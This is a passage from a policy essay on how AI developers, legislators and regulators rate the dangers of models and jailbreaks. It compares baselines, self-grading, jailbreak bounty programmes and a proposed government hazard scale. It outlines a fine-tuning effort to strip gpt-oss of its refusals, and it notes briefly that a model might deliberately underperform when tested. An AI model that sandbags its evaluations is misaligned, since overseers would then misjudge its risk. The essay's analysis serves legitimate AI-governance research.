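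OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI could give defenders an advantage. It recommends equipping them to find and fix weaknesses before offensive abilities become widely available. On this view, a model is most useful to defenders while its marginal risk is still high. This supports giving vetted defenders early access, but it doesn't justify ignoring the risk of a general release.

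A company also can't use a fixed level to decide which models need the most attention if every new model exceeds it. Wallace and colleagues think even small open-weight models might eventually reach High. If they do, restricting one more model might do little, and governments might do better to work on defences such as faster software repairs. But the fixed level would still have been useful as a warning that they needed those defences.

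### Baselines in laws and company rules

California's SB 53 measures danger against what is already available without AI. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the risk from information that people can get "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model" (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model), according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a competitor's chatbot, to show that information is already available.

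The exclusion is narrower than the usual claim that "the information is already public". It covers only information, so it wouldn't apply to a cyberattack that a model carried out by itself, even if free software could do the same. The information must also be public in a "substantially similar form", which would include a paragraph that a model repeats from an encyclopaedia but probably not a plan that it assembled from fifty papers.

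Legislators added the exclusion by amendment. An analysis from the California Legislature summarises it as covering information from "a publicly available source", without mentioning foundation models. Under that wording, developers could try to cite one another's models. The final wording may still let them do so indirectly. If someone posts a model's answer on a website, a developer might argue that the website is a source other than a foundation model, and the law doesn't address that case.

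Anthropic's jailbreak scale, by contrast, includes other AI models in its baseline. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by saying that weaker models could do the same things. That argument would therefore lower a jailbreak's rating on the scale, but it would not by itself satisfy California's exclusion.

This difference is partly justified. The jailbreak scale helps a company decide how urgently to respond to one bypass, so it makes sense to consider what is already available. SB 53 affects which risks a developer has to plan for over several years, and if the baseline rose with every release, developers would gradually have to plan for fewer of them.

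OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level.

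Fortune reported criticism of this clause when OpenAI published it. The public acknowledgement condition is valuable because it lets outsiders object, but the other conditions are looser. Suppose a competitor's filters stop 50% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 99%. OpenAI could weaken its filters to stop only 60% and still be more protective than the competitor. The test of whether this would "meaningfully" increase the overall risk also considers only the risk added by each change, so a series of companies could each make a small reduction and pass.

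The clause may change, since OpenAI is rewriting the framework. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. Competitors that agreed on common standards would have less reason to lower their own in response to one another.

METR's template for the EU Code waives some protections against theft for a model that is less capable than an existing open-weight model. The case for measuring danger against what is already available is most convincing here, because a thief has little reason to steal a model when a better one is free. However, a model that is weaker overall could still be stronger in a dangerous specialty.

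For biology, the template treats similarity to existing models as evidence of danger. It names three models that developers had treated as possibly dangerous, including Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent. If a new model gets similar biology scores, the template places it in the same risk tier by default and rules out releasing it with open weights. Under the marginal argument, a company could use the same scores to justify a release.

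### OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested it against both a fixed level and what was already available. In the model card, OpenAI considered whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach OpenAI's High threshold in biology or cybersecurity, and whether its release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. OpenAI answered no to both.

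Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing dangerous requests and then to do as well as possible at biology and hacking. They compared the resulting model with three open-weight models and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On a set of outside tests, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly three to five points above the open-weight model DeepSeek R1. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored as well, or nearly as well, as the ordinary gpt-oss. In cybersecurity, every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and none of the models could complete the simulated network attacks without hints.

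The comparison with open models probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own model, and the other open models might have done better if they had been fine-tuned too. But each company in the five-release example also reports a gain of a few points, so a small gain is less reassuring if many other releases follow.

The evidence that gpt-oss was below High is harder to assess. OpenAI relied partly on the comparison with o3. But METR (2025), which reviewed OpenAI's methods, reported that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. METR asked for clear criteria for the High rating, and OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not share them. Outsiders could download the open models and repeat the comparison with them, but they couldn't check how close gpt-oss had come to High.

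Wallace and colleagues gave more weight to marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what is already available, than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company can do little to intervene after it publishes a model's weights. This makes sense when the alternative is another open model, which nobody can withdraw either. But publishing weights also permanently raises the baseline for later releases, which is a reason to give the fixed level more weight too.

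### One model under three baselines

Company E's model from the earlier example can pass or fail depending only on the baseline it is compared with. In the table, a gain of five points counts as dangerous throughout, and the baseline varies.

| Baseline | Success rate without model E | Gain from model E | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10% | +20 points | Dangerous |
| Best AI on a fixed date, after model B | 18% | +12 points | Dangerous |
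| Best AI when company E releases its model | 26% | +4 points | Safe |

Freezing the baseline at a date prevents the slow rise that the marginal rule misses. In the example, it would flag model E as well as model D, which adds eight points to model B. METR's template similarly lets a developer run lighter tests on a new model if it is no riskier than a "safe reference model". That reference must have been on the market before 10 July 2025 or have passed a full assessment under the EU Code. The developer must also know how the reference model works and what safeguards it has, which rules out most competitors' closed models. A model that has had only lighter tests presumably can't become the next reference, so a developer couldn't build a chain of small increases.

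Any date chosen for a frozen baseline is somewhat arbitrary, and the baseline gets less realistic every year. A developer who compared a 2030 model with the tools of 2025 would learn how much the world had changed, but not whether withholding the model would still make a difference. Testers might also struggle to recreate the old baseline if companies had retired the models.

A baseline without AI doesn't depend on any company's release schedule, and developers can't meet it by citing one another's models. But it is becoming more difficult to measure. Many people now use AI every day, search engines include AI-written answers, and novices who have never learned anything from a model will be harder to find. Researchers can block AI tools during a trial, but they can't remove what participants have already learned from AI or every AI-written page on the web.

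Reporting both absolute and marginal results is the best of these remedies, because they inform different decisions. An absolute result, measured against a baseline without AI, shows how much protection an ability needs and whether governments should prepare for its misuse. A marginal result shows how much one company could achieve by holding its model back. Model E's developer could report both the 20-point absolute gain and the 4-point marginal gain. It might then release the model with strong safeguards and warn the government that novices now succeed three times as often as they would without AI.

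Reporting both the absolute and the marginal result would also give a company two chances to find a reassuring number. To prevent this, the company would have to publish its limits before testing and specify which result determines which decision. For example, it could require filters whenever the absolute result exceeds a limit, and use the marginal result only to decide whether to also delay the release. Under that rule, company E couldn't drop its filters because company D had already released a similar model.

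## Who assigns the rating, and proposals for a common scale

AI developers rate their own models and the jailbreaks that other people report to them. Even a company that publishes its limits before testing chooses the limits, runs the tests and interprets the results. Outside evaluators and government institutes supply some of the evidence but rarely decide the rating. The US government's response to Fable 5 was an exception.

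### What each rater knows and stands to gain

Developers have the most information, since they can test a model without its safeguards, read its reasoning and see how customers use it. They also have the most to lose from a high rating, which can mean extra security costs or a delayed release. In their article on jailbreak reporting, Gleave and the researcher Rich Barton-Cooper describe two further pressures. Developers like to boast that their models withstood outside testing, so accepting a report of a universal jailbreak is embarrassing. Legal scholars have also warned that a company's written record of a risk might later help plaintiffs prove negligence, which gives the company a reason not to create one.

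Companies have some incentive to rate a model's capabilities highly, because a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity also tells customers that the model is extraordinarily good at hacking. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra that rating even though the threshold's wording would have let it argue for a lower one. Companies are probably more tempted to underrate jailbreaks, because a severe jailbreak shows customers only that the company's filters failed.

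People who report jailbreaks have the opposite incentive, since a high rating can bring them a bounty or a reputation. They usually have access only to the public product, and many can't tell whether the instructions in a frightening answer about chemistry would work.

FAR.AI, a professional evaluator, has early access that lets it see more than the public does, but it needs the developers' goodwill to keep that access. Evaluators who test released models don't need developers to give them access. For example, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 78 model reports, based on benchmarks that the company writes itself. It gives attacks seeking help with chemical weapons a 5.7% chance of getting past the safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon in one attempt, compared with 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Using the same test on many developers' models allows such comparisons, but the percentages measure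 how often safeguards fail, not how much the answers would help an attacker. A testing company may also get more attention when it finds something alarming.

Government institutes can learn from intelligence agencies what real attackers are trying to do, but they often need a developer's permission to test a model. In the UK, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access as one of ten gaps in AI regulation. Officials have a reason to give high ratings because the public will blame them for an attack they failed to foresee but may never notice the benefits lost by delaying a model. They also have reasons to give low ones if they depend on companies for access or want their country's AI industry to grow.

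Government ratings aren't necessarily more transparent. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, the White House gave a few technology companies an outline of its framework for reviewing frontier models before it had published any specifics. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework.

### The complaint about self-grading

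Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that each developer grades jailbreaks with its own rubric, which outsiders can't see. A top-severity jailbreak at one developer "might barely raise an eyebrow with another", they write. When their article came out in August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Both ran bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which required researchers to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms barred participants from disclosing jailbreaks without its consent, even those it had already fixed.

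Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. SpaceXAI directed people to an email address instead. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed that address to report a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply.

Both writers find jailbreaks or run an organisation that does, so they have a stake in how developers treat such reports. Their account of the programmes' terms is still credible, since other people can check those terms. It is harder to check how often developers rate jailbreaks too low, because the agreements and private rubrics hide the cases that would show it.

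Developers have some good reasons for secrecy. An attacker could use a published jailbreak before the company fixes it. A description of what a company worries about could also help an attacker. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that Anthropic kept a list of specific weapons-related capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, and shared it only with selected bodies such as the AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum. Presumably, a public list would have shown attackers which kinds of help matter most. Test questions can also end up in training data, so Gray Swan keeps its questions private.

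These reasons justify hiding prompts, answers and some technical criteria, but not a whole rubric. Anthropic's public scale for cyber jailbreaks shows that a company can explain its levels without publishing an attack. A biological rubric would have to be vaguer, because a rule that gave the top rating for help with a particular step would reveal that the step was important. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that an independent expert hear appeals against a developer's grade. They would require senior managers to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and want developers to publish how often this happens.

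Anthropic already handles cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 more openly. Anyone can report one without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the government's intervention. That is plausible, but secrecy is also easier to defend in biology, because nobody can withdraw a published weapon recipe, whereas programmers can still fix a published software flaw.

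### How outsiders grade the frameworks

Independent assessors have also examined the policies that developers use to rate their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by SaferAI, scored twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall with methods already in use.

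SaferAI found it hard to predict from the frameworks what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitments. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, and did not make clear who made the final decision or could veto it. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer's role in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

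The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index assessed companies' practices as well as their documents. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that it gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, which indicates tests of uneven validity and little outside input. Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−.

These grades are also severity judgements of a sort. SaferAI acknowledges that its scoring is subjective, that it checks whether a commitment exists more than whether it is any good, and that a company may do more or less than its framework promises. A careful company with a short document could therefore score badly. But SaferAI published the quotation and reasoning behind each of its 780 scores, which is more explanation than researchers who report jailbreaks usually get, so a company can point to the exact judgement it disputes.

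Part of the vagueness may be deliberate. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework. A court can check whether a company kept a promise to pause if 20% of novices complete a certain task, but it has no such test for a promise to act on "severe" risk. This gives companies some incentive to publish vague thresholds, although $1 million is a small sum for the largest developers.

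### Proposals that leave the thresholds with developers

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let developers write most of the rules but have outsiders check their work. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), large developers would have to publish frameworks containing their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, subject to some minimum requirements, and undergo an independent compliance audit every year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report annually on whether the auditors remain independent of the companies, according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

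An audit like this can show whether a company kept its promises, but it can't make two companies' ratings comparable. Suppose one company sets its threshold at 10% of novices completing a stand-in task and another at 40%. If 25% of novices complete the task with each company's model, only the first company must add safeguards. Both can still pass their audits, unless the minimum requirements rule out the 40% threshold.

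Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a central clearinghouse that would receive reports of jailbreaks, grade them with one rubric, notify every affected company at once, and publish figures on their severity and how quickly companies fixed them. They take the idea from the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. FLARE-AI, a tool released by a group of university researchers in July 2026, sends reports of AI flaws to the same centre. A clearinghouse would remove the developer's conflict of interest over the grade, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave want participating companies to pay for the bounties, so it would need other funding or firm rules to stay independent.

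Developers accept some outside involvement. OpenAI, for example, supports common frameworks for transparency and wants public institutions to evaluate models before release. But the Institute for Security and Technology raises a practical objection in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its annotated version of an OpenAI blueprint for federal rules. It argues that the plan's most important requirements depend on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't yet exist and will probably take years to create.

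A September letter to the Senate from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations calls for mandatory, independent audits and binding standards written by government. Two of the signatories, FAR.AI and the Future of Life Institute, know the subject well, but they also test or grade developers and might have a larger role under such a law.

China is developing its own approach. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, includes an appendix of principles for grading AI safety risks. Even if every American company adopted a single scale, its levels might not match China's.

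### A government hazard scale

The most ambitious US proposal is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short policy document that circulated in November and names no author. Mills (2026) reports in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* that Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona made a similar argument that month, comparing AI with nuclear weapons and calling for "independent examiners in these companies". The resemblance suggests a connection with Kelly's office but doesn't establish who wrote the document.

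Under the proposal, the standards institute NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would then work inside the companies, with full access to models and facilities, and check whether the safeguards matched the risk. The document compares these examiners to the officials who oversee large banks and nuclear power plants.

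Embedded examiners would have far better access than outside evaluators do now, and they wouldn't need a company's goodwill to keep it. They might still come to share the company's outlook after years in its offices, a familiar worry in bank supervision. More importantly, the proposal doesn't specify who would assign a model to a level. If examiners checked only the safeguards and left the rating to the company, companies would still be grading themselves, but on a government scale. If examiners assigned the rating, the company would need a way to appeal.

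### Whether nuclear categories are a good model

The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities into three hazard categories by how far significant harm from an uncontained accident could spread. A Category 1 facility, typically a large reactor, could cause significant harm beyond the site. A Category 2 facility could cause it elsewhere on the site, and a Category 3 facility only close to the accident.

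For most facilities, staff begin with an inventory of radioactive material. They divide the amount of each isotope by the threshold quantity the department sets for it, then add the results. The building reaches the category if the total is at least 1. For example, a building with 60% of the Category 3 threshold for one isotope and 50% for another has a total of 1.1, which puts it in Category 3 even though neither isotope would have done so alone.

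Two features of this system would work well for AI. It rates the hazard before giving credit for safeguards, as OpenAI has done since 2025. It also uses fixed levels, so a building's category doesn't depend on how much plutonium the building next door holds. A government scale with these features would avoid the problem of five companies each adding a small step.

The measurement is much harder to copy. Two competent people who weigh the same plutonium will get nearly the same answer, but two teams that test the same model can get very different answers if one has better tools, allows more attempts or counts crashes as successes. A model might also deliberately underperform when tested.

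Amounts of radioactive material can also be added together, but abilities can't. A model that is 60% of the way to a biological threshold and 50% of the way to a cyber threshold has not crossed a combined one. Some combinations of abilities may still be dangerous, such as hacking skill with long-term planning, but there is no agreed formula for calculating how dangerous they are.

The amount of computing power used to train a model is the closest AI equivalent to grams of plutonium. The FRONTIER Act uses it, along with revenue and spending, to determine which developers the law covers. This is sensible because computing power is fairly easy to count. But computing power would be a poor hazard rating, since developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount.

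The nuclear thresholds also depend on assumptions about how material would escape and how much radiation people nearby would receive. When the department's nuclear weapons agency adopted newer dose estimates, its Category 3 threshold for plutonium-239 rose from 8.4 grams to 38.6 grams. Officials could likewise revise an AI threshold as evidence improved. But nuclear officials had a physical model to update, and there is no accepted way to convert a virology test score into expected deaths.

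Biosafety levels, the proposal's other model, are closer to what AI would need because experts assign them by judgement. But an AI scheme would need separate scales for AI models and safeguards, as biology has with risk groups and biosafety levels, and rules connecting the two. The agencies would have only six months to publish the levels, so they would probably have to borrow many of the developers' existing tests.

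### How to test a shared scale

A common scale is useful only if different people apply it in the same way. Its designers could test this by giving the same cases to assessors from several developers, government agencies and independent organisations. Each would rate them without seeing the developer's rating or anyone else's. Many of the cases should be near the boundaries, especially between no capability gain and a small one, where Anthropic's draft is most sensitive. Some assessors should rate a few cases again months later, because users of CVSS often disagreed with their own earlier scores.

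The designers would then have to publish more than the percentage of matching ratings. Suppose two assessors sort 100 jailbreaks into minor and serious:

| | B rates it minor | B rates it serious |
|---|---|---|
| A rates it minor | 83 | 7 |
| A rates it serious | 7 | 3 |

The two raters agree on 86 of the 100 cases, but because each rates 90 as minor, they would agree on about 82 by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for this, is (86 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82), or 0.22, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agree on only three of the 17 cases that at least one of them rates as serious, so a government that acted only on serious jailbreaks would get very different advice depending on which rater it asked.

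Running the test would be awkward because the most important cases are also the most dangerous to share. Short, sanitised descriptions would be safer, but assessors could then disagree simply because they lacked context. It might be better for vetted assessors to examine the full evidence in a secure setting.

Assessors can agree on ratings that are wrong, so someone would also have to compare the ratings with later events. Suppose assessors rate 200 jailbreaks and put 40 in the top two levels. Over the next year, attackers use eight of those 40 and two of the other 160. The highly rated jailbreaks were 16 times as likely to be used (20% against 1.25%), which would be good evidence that the scale identifies what attackers want. Testing whether it also measures severity would require comparing the damage done in each attack.

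Acting on a good rating can also prevent the incidents that would confirm it. If a company fixes every top-level jailbreak within a day, attackers may use few of them, and the ratings will look too high. To account for this, analysts would have to record how long each jailbreak stayed open and compare those that were open for similar lengths of time. The Hugging Face break-in would also be a hard test for the proposed hazard scale, because OpenAI had not given its top rating to the model involved.

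It is unclear whether anyone has run all these tests on an AI severity scale. The closest results come from the CVSS survey by Wunder and colleagues and Anthropic's check of Mythos Preview's ratings, but both concern software flaws rather than models or jailbreaks.

Anthropic's cyber programme could be an easy place to start measuring how often companies agree on severity, because researchers may report the same jailbreak to other companies. If each company scored it on the Frontier Model Forum's criteria before seeing the others' scores, the Forum could publish how often they agreed. Some differences in scores would be legitimate because the companies' models differ. Every company would also have to score the same output from the same model to separate these differences from disagreements about the scale.
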